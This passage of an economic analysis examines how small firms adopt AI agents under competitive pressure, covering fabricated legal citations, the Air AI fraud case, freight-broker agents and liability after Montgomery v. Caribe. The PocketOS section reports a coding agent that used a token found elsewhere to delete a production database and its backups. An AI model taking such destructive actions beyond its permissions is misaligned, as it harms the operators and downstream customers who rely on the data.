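Large firms have had these failures too. Pfefferkorn's sample includes K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, each with more than 1,000 lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a New York bankruptcy judge for a motion with AI-generated errors. The firm had detailed AI policies and compulsory training, but according to Mukunda's *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (2026), its lawyers didn't follow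 them and a second review also missed the errors. The filing was urgent, and under that pressure even a firm with money for two layers of checking can fail at both.

Law is a fragmented industry but not always a low-margin one. One successful contingent-fee case can pay for a year of a solo lawyer's work, and firms like Sullivan & Cromwell are highly profitable. The filings are therefore better evidence about thin safety margins, meaning a lack of time and second readers, than about thin profit margins. A truckload carrier has thin margins of both kinds.

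### Are the cases declining?

The number of cases has grown greatly since Pfefferkorn's analysis. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted 11 American cases in the database from 2023, 37 from 2024, 524 from 2025 and 668 from the first seven months of 2026. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, put the American total at 1,492 by October 12, of which 587 involved a lawyer and 885 involved a person without a lawyer. Pfefferkorn's 114 cases are about a fifth of the lawyer cases now on record. The database doesn't record firm size, so updating the 90% figure would mean looking up hundreds of firms by hand.

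New cases appear to be declining. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the worldwide total at 2,334 by late November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for most of the drop, and thinks there are not that many cases overall.

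Part of the drop may be due to a delay in recording cases. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a worldwide total of 712 at the end of December 2025. The latest total, minus the 1,390 cases logged for 2026, leaves 944 for earlier years, so Charlotin must have found more than 200 older cases since then. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

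Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models invent fewer citations. They gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of false citations fell from about 25% in the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% in the best model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the 1.23% rate and a 74% chance at the 6.57% rate.

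These results don't contradict Charlotin, because the tests stopped at GPT-5.1 and much stronger models came out during 2026. But they show that lawyers couldn't assume each new default model would be safer than the last. Anyone who learned in 2024 that the errors had nearly disappeared, and so checked less, would have been worse off a year later.

Using AI to check AI helps only partly. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked models to find them. An agent built on GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors overall, but only about half of the wrong page references. Its other scores imply that more than half of its warnings were false alarms. A lawyer who was already short of time would still have to follow up each warning.

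### Who paid for the bad citations

The lawyers often paid little. In the Vaquill AI count, 158 of the 587 American lawyer cases record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. If checking a brief takes two hours and the lawyer values an hour at $200, skipping the check saves $400. That is more than the expected loss from a $3,000 fine unless the chance of being fined is above about 13%. This leaves out the risk to the lawyer's license and reputation, which may be larger. Judges referred 59 American matters to disciplinary authorities in 2025, by Langham's count.

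Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) describes a trademark case in which a solo lawyer submitted filings with nonexistent cases or misattributed quotations on three occasions. The client lost the case as a result, because the judge entered a default judgment against it.

Opposing parties spend time searching for cases that don't exist, and are sometimes compensated for it. An Illinois court ordered a large firm to pay the other side $49,500 and one of its lawyers to pay $10,000, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026). Courts are less able to recoup the time they spend. Bloomberg Law quotes a judge in Laredo, Texas, who complained that one of the country's busiest dockets had "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations.

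A lawyer who skips the check therefore keeps all the time saved but bears only part of the harm from any errors. This is the same situation as the two-firm game when failures do little harm to the firm that deploys, except that a judge oversees the lawyer's work. Businesses outside law rarely have similar oversight.

### Air AI and the small firms that bought it

Air AI sold small businesses what it called conversational AI, which it claimed could replace human customer service staff. It also sold coaching, a support package called the "Air AI Access Card", and licenses to resell its services. The US Federal Trade Commission sued the company and its three owners in August 2025. It alleged that they had made false promises since at least February 2023, and that buyers, many of them small business owners, had lost as much as $250,000 and often ended up in debt.

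According to the complaint, Air AI told buyers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months, and promised a full refund to anyone who did not make a set amount, typically two or three times their investment. When buyers asked for the refund, the company usually delayed and then stopped replying.

Akerlof thought that guarantees, among other institutions, could rescue a market in which buyers cannot judge quality. A guarantee reassures buyers because it should be too expensive for a seller of bad products to offer. That reasoning fails if the seller never intends to pay or has no money left when the claims arrive.

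Air AI and its owners settled with the FTC in March 2026. The FTC announced an $18 million judgment but suspended most of it because they could not pay. They have to pay $50,000, a fifth of what the worst-hit buyers allegedly lost. The settlement also bans them from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without evidence.

This is the judgment-proof problem on the seller's side. A contractor considering an AI product usually asks whether it works, but the Air AI buyers also needed to know whether the company could pay if the product failed. A small firm is unlikely to see a private startup's accounts.

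The case is limited evidence about immature agents. It settled, so no court tested the allegations at trial. The FTC accused Air AI of misrepresenting how well its services performed, but the complaint is mainly about money that buyers never earned and refunds they never got, and the FTC's announcements do not include how often the phone agent made mistakes on calls. Many buyers also seem to have wanted a new source of income, including from reselling, which is a different motive from a plumber's fear of losing calls to a rival.

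### PocketOS and the car rental firms

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, used the coding agent Cursor, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) dates the failure to April 24, 2026.

The agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when it ran into a login error. It tried to fix the error by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated place. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that Crane had created the token only to manage web addresses and did not know it also allowed deletions. The volume contained the live database and its backups, and deleting it took about nine seconds.

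Railway had built a safeguard for people using its dashboard, who had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. The safeguard did not cover programs that sent the same command directly, as the agent did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Later reports agree that Railway recovered PocketOS's data, although early coverage made the loss sound permanent. In an early report, Heise online described rental firms working from a three-month-old backup while PocketOS rebuilt the missing bookings from emails, payment records and calendars. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the recovery took about 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Tom's Hardware says the restoration was apparently complete. Railway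 had kept separate disaster backups, and the deletion had only made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable.

Leib reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours, the figure in Crane's post of Saturday, April 25. But Crane didn't announce the recovery until Sunday, so the rental firms probably went without their current data for about two days. The firms, including the staff who hand car keys to customers with reservations, had no say in whether PocketOS used an agent or what the agent could delete.

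Surveys show that few small firms use AI agents that take over real work. The PocketOS case mainly adds that a firm that has never bought an agent can still depend on one through its supplier, and its exposure then depends on the supplier's care. All of the rental firms could have answered "no" to a survey asking whether they used AI agents. No figure has appeared for their losses, so the case shows who was exposed but not how much they lost.

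Crane criticized Railway for carrying out the command without confirmation, while Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with full permissions. Both descriptions fit the facts. Railway has since made all deletions reversible for 48 hours, which protects its other customers regardless of why an agent deletes data. Crane also published the agent's written account of guessing without checking, but this is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a convincing explanation whether or not it is accurate.

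PocketOS is a software business, so it doesn't fit the picture of an owner who cannot judge software. Crane told ABC News "I thought we were protected" and said the industry was "moving at lightning speed". Asked about continuing to use AI, Crane said "you'd be stupid not to". This sounds like competitive pressure, although Crane did not mention losing business to a rival. It also suggests that one serious failure may not change a firm's behavior if somebody else repairs the damage for free.

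### The failures that leave no record

Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and Railway's chief executive got involved personally. But when another small customer lost a volume on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did, and asked for help on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026).

In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the operator of a children's science franchise in Atlantic Canada asked for the same rescue PocketOS had received. Staff answered that the cases were different because a command inside the database had deleted the franchise's data, whereas PocketOS's whole volume had been deleted. That is a real technical difference. The threads do not establish whether an agent caused either loss, or whether publicity got PocketOS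 better treatment. They show that two small firms can lose their data on the same service in the same year and nobody outside a support forum may notice.

Incident records cannot supply a failure rate. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, divides roughly 40 million American cases filed since January 2023 by about 955 documented incidents and gets about one incident per 41,000 cases. As Clio acknowledges, this counts only the errors that somebody caught. The 40 million cases also include those in which no one used AI. If lawyers used AI in a tenth of the cases, the rate among those would be ten times higher, but nobody knows the actual fraction.

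Errors are also easiest to find in law, because a citation is either real or not and the opponent has a motive to look it up. Nobody has that motive when an AI receptionist quotes the wrong price. A difference in the number of recorded incidents between law and plumbing would therefore mostly reflect how closely people check.

The effect of competition is even harder to see, because we would have to compare similar organizations that face different amounts of it. Pfefferkorn's data permit one crude comparison, with government lawyers, who don't compete for clients. Based on the Federal Judicial Center's survey, we would expect them to account for about eight of the 129 entities, but they account for two. Competition could explain the gap, but government offices may also have adopted AI more slowly or supervised their lawyers more closely. Larger private firms compete hard for clients and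 also appear less often than expected, so size and supervision explain the pattern at least as well as competition does.

### Contracts, insurance and the law

A small firm that loses money because of an agent's mistake may recover little from the vendor. Software contracts commonly limit the vendor's total liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous year, and exclude lost profits. The median small firm paying for AI in the Chase records spent about $30 a month, so this cap would limit its recovery to about $360. A firm paying $300 a month for an agent could recover at most $3,600, which may not cover the loss on one badly underpriced job.

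A chain of suppliers makes it harder to recover losses. A rental firm that lost bookings in April would normally have a contract with PocketOS but not with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway. If PocketOS's terms capped its liability, the rental firm could recover no more than the cap, even if the fault lay further up the chain. PocketOS could claim from its own suppliers only what its contracts with them allowed.

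Vendors have good reasons to cap their liability. A company with 10,000 customers paying $30 a month cannot promise to cover each customer's worst possible loss, since it doesn't know what they will use the product for. Without a cap it would charge more or refuse customers it considered risky, probably including many small firms. But a cap also removes much of the vendor's reason to test. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's conditions for honest sellers include a legal claim against a seller who supplies something inadequate, and a claim capped at a year's fees, $360, is very weak.

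An owner's general liability insurance may not cover what the vendor doesn't. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI from these policies. The exclusion matters most for the injuries and property damage that the policies exist to cover, such as a client falling ill because an agent cancelled a visit. A wrong quote or a lost booking usually causes only financial loss, which general liability policies tend not to cover even without the new clause.

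An insurance exclusion for AI could make a firm more careful, though less so if the firm has too few assets to pay a judgment against it. An insurer would do more for safety by covering AI on condition that the firm keep call logs and limit the agent's permissions than by refusing to cover it.

Laws on AI have generally reduced small firms' duties or the penalties they face. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets the maximum fine for breaking its rules on high-risk systems at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A firm with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €60,000, though it still has duties under the Act.

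Colorado's 2024 act went further and removed some duties. A business with fewer than 50 full-time employees that did not train the system on its own data could skip the risk management program and the impact assessment (an analysis of how the system might treat people unfairly) if it met certain other conditions. It still had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and tell people when AI was involved in an important decision about them. Colorado's legislature postponed the act in 2025, and the European Commission proposed later that year to delay the duties for high-risk systems. The original texts therefore show how lawmakers treat small firms, but not what firms must do now.

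Both laws focus mainly on decisions such as hiring, lending and access to essential services, rather than on the typical small-business agent. Most of the rules would not apply to a plumber's booking agent, whatever the size of the business, but they could apply to an agent that decided which home-care clients got a visit.

The best argument for such exemptions is the fixed cost of testing, which Colorado's act partly addressed by letting small firms rely on the developer's assessment. But an exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees covers nearly all American firms, and the developer's assessment can't catch errors that come from a firm's own records and instructions.

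## Freight brokerage: agents in a thin-margin industry

Freight brokers nearly meet the conditions the treadmill argument assumes. Thousands of them sell nearly the same service at thin profit margins, and they do most of their work by phone and email. A broker usually owns no trucks, but it chooses which carrier hauls each load, so its mistakes can also injure people.

### How a broker earns its money

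A manufacturer with a load to move from Chicago to Atlanta might pay a broker $2,000. The broker advertises the load, negotiates with carriers that call about it, checks that the chosen carrier is fit to haul it, and tracks the truck until it arrives. If the carrier agrees to $1,760, the broker keeps $240, a gross margin of 12%. The broker pays for staff, software and insurance out of that $240. The median gross margin was about 12% in December 2025, according to Triumph, a payments company that serves brokers.

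Roughly 28,000 brokers arrange about a third of American freight, according to Claims Journal's *Landmark Supreme Court Ruling Is Upending How America Moves Its Goods* (2026). They charge shippers, the businesses with goods to move, either a contract rate that holds for months or a spot rate for one load on one day. A broker that has promised a contract rate often has to hire the truck at the spot rate, so it gains when spot rates fall and loses when they rise. In FreightWaves' *The Perfect Storm*, chief executive Craig Fuller argues that rising spot rates and weak demand are the worst combination for brokers, because shippers can then find other trucks and refuse to pay more.

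U.S. Bank (2026), which publishes a freight index, reported that spot rates rose 23.3% before fuel between March 2025 and February 2026, while contract rates rose only 5.0% and freight volume fell. U.S. Bank later put the gap between the two rates at about 11 cents a mile, down from 39. On a 700-mile trip, a broker that sold at the average contract rate and bought at the average spot rate would have kept $273 before and $77 after.

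Large brokers' gross margins fell less than that, partly because they also sell at spot rates. RXO's fell from 16% to 14.2% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to Carrier Atlas's *RXO Posts $6M Q1 EBITDA, Forecasts Up to $37M in Q2*. Its adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation fell from $22 million to $6 million. On revenue of $1.4 billion, that is less than $9 per $2,000 load. J.B. Hunt's brokerage increased revenue by 49% in the second quarter, but its gross margin fell from 15.5% to 12.5%, according to *Freight Broker Margin Compression*, a blog post by the software vendor ARK TMS. FreightWaves' *Spot to contract rate spread contraction tests 3PLs* describes the squeeze as normal in a tightening market and likely to ease as brokers renegotiate contracts.

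Small brokers may have escaped the worst, since most of them only get spot loads (*Brokers making a killing on record-high spot rates?*, Overdrive). In a survey by Bloomberg Intelligence and Truckstop, an online marketplace for loads, 63% of brokers had higher revenue in the first half of 2026, though 43% had lower margins than in the previous half-year (*Truckstop, Bloomberg*, by Guthrie, 2026). 83% expected more brokers to go out of business, and they blamed poor management (48%), low rates (24%) and a lack of capital (11%). Some brokers may count slow adoption of technology as poor management, but nothing in the survey suggests that they see AI as the main threat to their business.

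### Agents at the largest brokers

C.H. Robinson, one of the largest American brokers, has made the most public move to agents. In March, C.H. Robinson (2026) reported that it had hundreds of connected agents, which quote a price in 32 seconds, process an order in 90 seconds and book appointments at 42,000 locations. Its chief executive, Dave Bozeman, told Fortune (2026) that agents now track loads, schedule appointments and answer quote requests, work that once took hundreds of people. The company has cut its headcount by 33.7%, according to Carrier Atlas.

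In *C.H. Robinson Extends Multi-Year Outperformance in Q2 2026* (Ohlemeier, 2026), the company reports a productivity gain of more than 60% since the end of 2022. It kept its gross profit per truckload steady while spot rates climbed, and its North American volume outgrew the market for the 13th quarter in a row. The treadmill argument predicts these results for an early adopter. However, C.H. Robinson also reorganized its work using lean manufacturing methods, and its size gives it other advantages, so the results don't isolate the effect of the agents.

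C.H. Robinson's evidence on quality is weaker. The company compared truckload shipments between January 2024 and January 2026 and found that on-time pickups were 7% better when agents had handled the orders and appointments. But the agents may have been given simpler orders, which would have gone more smoothly anyway. The company published no error rate with these figures. It said in an earlier Transport Topics report, *C.H. Robinson Expands AI Agents Across Shipment Life Cycle*, that its agents had completed more than 3 million tasks. Even a 1% error rate would have meant more than 30,000 mistakes. C.H. Robinson built the agents and sees every load, so it can count the mistakes and correct the agents.

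### What small brokers can buy

A broker with six employees rents an agent instead. CloneOps.ai, for example, sells agents that handle routine calls about tracking and scheduling and copy the details into the broker's records, according to Transport Topics' *The Freight Broker of the Future*. Isometrik AI's *AI for Freight Brokers*, a vendor's guide, claims that software can cut the time needed to vet a carrier from between 30 and 60 minutes to "Seconds via API", meaning an automatic database lookup.

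For a broker that has not bought an agent, the strongest pressure comes from claims about labor savings. In early 2026, shares in large brokers fell sharply after a company called Algorhythm said that operators using its platform could each manage more than 2,000 loads a year, compared with the usual 500 or so (Overdrive's *Will AI kill brokerages?*). If an employee costs $60,000 a year, the labor cost per load would fall from $120 to $30. A rival could pass half of that $90 saving on to shippers and still earn more than before, while a broker without the tool would have to cut its price by $45 a load to match. Algorhythm sells the platform, and investors were reacting to its announcement, not to independent results.

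There are no public figures on how many small brokers use agents. Transportation firms ranked near the bottom in the Census Bureau's figures for AI use in general. The consultancy BCG (2026) surveyed more than 180 logistics providers and shippers in January and found that about 40% of the providers had moved beyond pilots, but only about one in ten had scaled AI across their core operations. The respondents came from four world regions, and BCG had support from a logistics software company. A North American survey in November 2025, reported by Air Freight News, found that only a small minority of respondents were piloting or using agents, while 23% planned a pilot within a year.

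### One carrier call, step by step

The stakes of a call depend on what the agent may decide. In slides from May 2026, C.H. Robinson outlines an example in which its system finds that a shipment has no pickup confirmation, and the agent calls the carrier to ask whether the truck collected it. The carrier replies that the product was not ready, and the system works out the next steps, with a person available for exceptions. Little is at stake in this call because somebody can call again if the agent gets the answer wrong.

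A booking call is riskier because the agent spends the broker's money and picks the truck. The table shows an example booking for the $2,000 load from Chicago to Atlanta, assuming the agent works without approval.

| What the agent does | Possible error | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the carrier's federal registration number | One wrong digit brings up another company's record | Safety |
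| Checks the carrier's authority to operate, insurance and safety record | Treats a missing record as a pass | Safety |
| Describes the load | Gives too low a weight | Safety, if the truck ends up overloaded |
| Agrees on a price | Accepts $1,860 instead of $1,680 | Money: $180 |
| Sets pickup and delivery times | Promises 700 miles overnight | Safety |
| Sends the contract and pickup details | Sends them to an impostor | Money: the whole cargo |
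| Tracks the truck | Fails to report a delay | Mostly money |

The delivery time affects safety because 700 miles takes almost 13 hours at 55 miles an hour, and a driver may drive for only 11 before a long rest. A carrier that accepts the schedule has a reason to break that limit. Theft is already common. Lindic and Jaroslawski report in *Brokers Winning Nervously* (2026) that FLS Transportation, a logistics company in Georgia, catches somebody trying to steal a load about once a day and recently lost $650,000 worth of tools. A broker making a gross profit of $240 a load would need about 2,700 loads to cover that loss.

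An owner will notice the $180 pricing error in the accounts, probably soon. An error in vetting a carrier is much harder to spot, because most badly run trucks still arrive without a crash. A year of successful deliveries is therefore weak evidence that an agent turns away unsafe carriers.

Ordinary trial calls are also poor at finding vetting errors. If one caller in 50 is a carrier the broker should refuse, 300 calls include about six of them. An agent that wrongly accepts one in ten unsuitable carriers would still refuse all six more than half the time. The owner could learn more by calling the agent 29 times while posing as carriers it should refuse. An agent with that error rate would handle all 29 calls correctly only about 5% of the time. The owner could also have ordinary software, rather than the language model, block any carrier that fails a written rule. Neither precaution costs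 much, but the owner has to know that vetting needs them.

### The Supreme Court and the unsafe carrier

Until May 2026, a broker sued for choosing an unsafe carrier could often argue that federal law blocked the claim. The Federal Aviation Administration Authorization Act generally stops states from regulating brokers' prices, routes and services, but it preserves their authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether that exception covered lawsuits against brokers.

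Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck from the carrier Caribe Transport II hit his truck, which was stopped at the side of an Illinois road. C.H. Robinson had arranged Caribe's load. Montgomery argued that C.H. Robinson should not have hired Caribe, which had a "conditional" federal safety rating and alleged problems with driver qualifications, working hours, maintenance and crashes, according to Colodny Fass' *Brokers After Montgomery*.

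On May 14, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II* that the negligent-hiring claim against the broker C.H. Robinson could go ahead. Hanson Bridgett's *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers Survive FAAAA Preemption* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the safety exception applies because requiring a broker to take ordinary care in choosing a carrier concerns the trucks that will haul the goods. The Court did not decide whether C.H. Robinson had been careless and sent the case back to the appeals court. It also did not define reasonable care, which leaves the standard to each state's law.

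Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, wrote separately that brokers who vet carriers reasonably and hire reputable ones should be able to defend themselves. Two later cases suggest this protection has limits. On July 23, a Texas jury recommended $604 million in damages against C.H. Robinson and two other defendants over a 2021 crash in Mississippi that killed four people. C.H. Robinson plans to appeal and says the carrier had safely completed almost 270 loads and held the top federal safety rating. According to Lindic and Jaroslawski, the jury found that the driver was C.H. Robinson's "borrowed employee". A broker liable on that ground is responsible for the driver's fault even if it chose the carrier carefully.

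In the second case, in Nevada, a smaller broker, Aone Brokerage, said it had vetted the carrier involved in a fatal crash. Its owner had admitted knowing that the carrier had a history of passing loads on to others, as it did with this one. Lindic and Jaroslawski report that a federal court held Aone could be liable because that knowledge was enough to defeat its defense. A phone agent makes this kind of failure more likely. An owner's doubts about a carrier may exist only in memory, as consent rules did at the simulated Hong Kong firm, and an agent that checks only a federal database would book the carrier anyway.

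### What the ruling does to a small broker's incentives

Suppose a broker spends 45 minutes vetting each of 500 new carriers a year, which costs $11,250 at $30 an hour. Suppose skipping that work raises the annual chance of a $10 million claim by one in 250, an expected loss of $40,000 a year. These figures are only meant to illustrate the effect of the ruling.

Before the ruling, a broker in a court that blocked such claims had no legal reason to spend the $11,250 on vetting. After it, a broker with $500,000 in assets and no insurance can lose at most $500,000, so it values the risk at only $2,000 a year. On these figures, vetting pays only for brokers with more than about $2.8 million in assets. The ruling therefore gives the smallest brokers a much weaker reason to vet than large ones, which is an example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem. The defense that Kavanaugh described strengthens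 the incentive beyond this estimate, since a careful broker might avoid liability altogether.

Insurers could close some of the gap. Two have left the freight-broker market since the Texas verdict, according to Thom Albrecht of the insurance firm Reliance Partners, whom Lindic and Jaroslawski interviewed. Albrecht says that a broker with $30 million to $40 million in revenue that used to pay about $10,000 a year for extra coverage could now pay $30,000 to $40,000. At $2,000 a load, the increase is a bearable $1 to $2 per load. Insurers may have a bigger effect through what they ask for before renewing coverage. TrueNorth's *Supreme Court showdown* describes their expectations as an informal benchmark for brokers' behavior. Reliance and TrueNorth both sell insurance services and benefit when brokers worry about coverage.

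At least one small broker has responded far more strongly than the arithmetic predicts. Daniel Ilg runs ILG Logistics, an Illinois business his father started. Its staff had 15,000 to 18,000 carriers to choose from before the ruling and now have a little over 8,000, according to Claims Journal. They screen carriers only on government safety data and no longer consider past dealings. Ilg does not think that half the carriers became unsafe, but he expects safety data to hold up better in court than relationships. An owner who has spent two decades in the family business may care about losing it for reasons that a calculation based on assets leaves out.

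Ilg's method would be easy to automate. Software can apply the same rule to every carrier and log the result, and Hanson Bridgett advises brokers to standardize their vetting and document it at the time. In the Truckstop survey, 18% of brokers expected the ruling's biggest effect to be more investment in vetting tools. An agent that vets carriers reliably could be safer than a tired employee. But brokers have an incentive to keep a defensible record, which only partly overlaps with hiring safe carriers. Federal regulators have never rated most carriers, so a strict rule turns away many safe small firms, while a loose one lets through carriers whose safety the data don't show.

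An agent that stays in frequent touch with drivers may also add to the broker's legal risk. Albrecht heard secondhand, from someone connected to the Texas trial, that the driver's use of C.H. Robinson's app contributed to the "borrowed employee" finding. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) similarly warns that brokers must oversee carriers without seeming to control them. An agent that phones a driver every two hours with instructions would be hard to present as oversight alone.

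A shortage of trucks, however, gives brokers a reason to be less selective about carriers. In the Truckstop survey, 86% of brokers said it had become harder to find carriers. A broker that can't cover a load may lose the customer that week, while a lawsuit over a bad choice of carrier may never come. Nobody has published data comparing the crash records of carriers that agents chose with those that people chose, so it is unknown whether agents have made the choice of carriers better or worse.

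### Why some brokers hold back

The trade press gets brokers' reasons for waiting mostly from their vendors. Chadd Olesen, who runs the pricing-software company AVRL, told Transport Topics that brokers are conservative about spending and want a clear return. Jonathan Salama of Transfix, another software company, blamed pay, because employees who earn money only when they handle a load gain nothing from automating it. He also predicted that brokers without clear strategies for pricing, carriers and operations won't last another five to ten years, a forecast that helps sell Transfix's products.

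Other reasons are about whether the tools work. Ryan Schreiber of the consultancy Metafora said an agent has to connect a text message from ten minutes ago with the phone call happening now, which is harder than handling either alone. Small trucking firms lack an IT department, a process for evaluating vendors and the slack for a three-month pilot, according to Numeo's *The State of Carrier AI Adoption in 2026*. Numeo sells AI to those firms, so it has little reason to exaggerate the obstacles. A six-person broker probably faces the same ones.

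Schreiber's example of a good use is an agent that gives a delivery number to a driver who arrives at a warehouse at 3 a.m. without one, so the broker doesn't have to wake up. A broker could start with a task like this, where a wrong answer means a second phone call, and leave pricing and carrier selection to people.

Eric Rempel of Redwood Logistics, a large logistics company, said that staff go back to their old methods if a new tool fails more than a couple of times. That gives vendors a reason to fix failures staff can see, such as a wrong price or a missed appointment. Staff would rarely see an agent accept an unsafe carrier, so this pressure does little to correct that error, even though it could kill someone.

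## Profit margins and accident rates

A small broker may let an AI agent vet carriers unsupervised because it cannot afford to check the agent's work. This concern assumes that competition makes firms poor and that poor firms spend less on safety. Either claim could be true without the other. A firm can be poor because its customers have moved away, and a firm losing profits to rivals might cut advertising before maintenance. Economists have tested both claims using government records of plane accidents and workplace injuries.

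### Airlines with thinner margins had more accidents

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. It counted accidents that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged the aircraft, and modeled them with a Poisson distribution, which suits rare events. In the model, an airline's expected accidents equal its departures multiplied by an accident rate, which depends on the airline's operating margin in the previous year, its flight lengths, its experience, where it flies, and conditions that all airlines shared that year. Rose used the previous year's margin because a crash costs money and could itself lower the margin in the year it happens.

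In the main estimate, a margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with an accident rate 7.4% lower, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The result falls just short of significance at the 5% level. The link was stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because some managers are good at both making money and preventing accidents, since an airline's usual quality of management cannot explain why it was safer in its more profitable years.

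The link between profit margins and accidents was strongest at airlines with fewer than 75,000 departures a year. At these airlines, a margin five points lower was associated with roughly 11% to 15% more accidents, while the six largest airlines showed no clear link. This difference between small and large airlines could be due to chance, so Rose also examined incidents, which are hazardous events that end without serious harm and are much more common than accidents. At small airlines, each extra point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, and the difference by airline size was far too large to be due to chance. These small airlines lost an average of 0.8% of revenue, close to the figure for American flatbed carriers in 2025.

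Rose suggests that small airlines had more freedom to vary their safety spending, because regulators watched the largest airlines more closely and large firms could raise money more easily. But even the small airlines in the study were big businesses. The study left out commuter airlines, which fly small planes on short routes, for lack of financial data.

The effect of profit margins on accident rates is real but modest. If trucking companies behaved like Rose's small airlines, the three-point gap in margins between tank and truckload carriers would correspond to about 6% to 9% more accidents. Other differences between firms matter far more. Moses and Savage report that the smallest commuter airlines had 4.08 passenger deaths per million boardings between 1979 and 1985, compared with 0.38 at the large jet airlines. Much of that gap probably comes from the aircraft and airports that commuter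 airlines use.

### What happens when a factory's owner gains or loses cash

Comparing an airline with itself over time does not rule out that worsening management both lowers profits and causes more accidents. The ideal test would give money to randomly chosen firms and count their accidents afterward. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, looked for the closest substitute, events that change a company's cash for reasons unrelated to how it runs its factories. They matched government injury records for 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 publicly traded companies.

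They found three such events. In 2004, a tax law let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave extra cash only to companies with profits abroad. In late 2007, credit became scarce, which hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt coming due. Between 2002 and 2008, the price of oil rose from about $25 to over $130 a barrel, and oil producers could pass some of the extra revenue to factories they owned in other industries.

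For each event, Cohn and Wardlaw paired factories whose owners gained or lost cash with similar factories whose owners did not, and compared how injuries changed. Suppose injuries fall from 50 to 45 at factories whose owner received a windfall, and from 50 to 48 at the others. Two of the five injuries would probably have disappeared anyway, which leaves three to attribute to the cash. Long-standing bad management can't explain this difference, because it was there before the windfall too.

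The table shows how much Cohn and Wardlaw expect injury rates to change if a company's yearly cash flow changes by one standard deviation, or about 15% of its assets.

| Event | Effect on cash | Estimated change in injury rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax law | Gain | 8.7% lower | Weaker when the paired factories are in the same industry |
| 2007–08 credit crisis | Loss | 11.9% higher | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
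| Oil price changes | Gain as the price rises | 8.4% lower | Only 150 affected factories, owned by 19 companies |

Each event has a weakness as evidence, but the three events affected largely different companies, so a hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern in all three. The percentages are extrapolations, because the tax law and the credit crisis changed cash flow by only about three-tenths of the amount in the table, and injury rates moved by 2% to 3%. The effect of cash on injury rates was larger at companies with more debt.

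Cohn and Wardlaw also estimate that each additional injury costs the company about $99,000 in higher wages, lost production and other expenses, though they describe the figure as rough. If it is close to right, companies short of cash cut safety spending that would have paid for itself later.

### Debt and the lowest margins

Profit margins seem to matter most for workplace safety at companies with the lowest margins. In *Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment In Workplace Safety*, Filer and Golbe (2003) used federal safety inspections in 13 large US industries from 1972 to 1987 and found that higher margins went with safer workplaces only at the lowest levels of operating margin. That fits the idea that a company with a 15% margin can afford the same precautions as one with a 12% margin, while a company near zero has to choose between safety and other spending.

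An earlier version, Golbe and Filer's *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, covers 5,492 inspections at 793 plants, all owned by large listed companies. The average operating margin was 10%, and only about 3% of inspections were at companies losing money, so the finding about low margins rests on a small part of the sample. Golbe and Filer urge considerable caution in extending the results to small firms.

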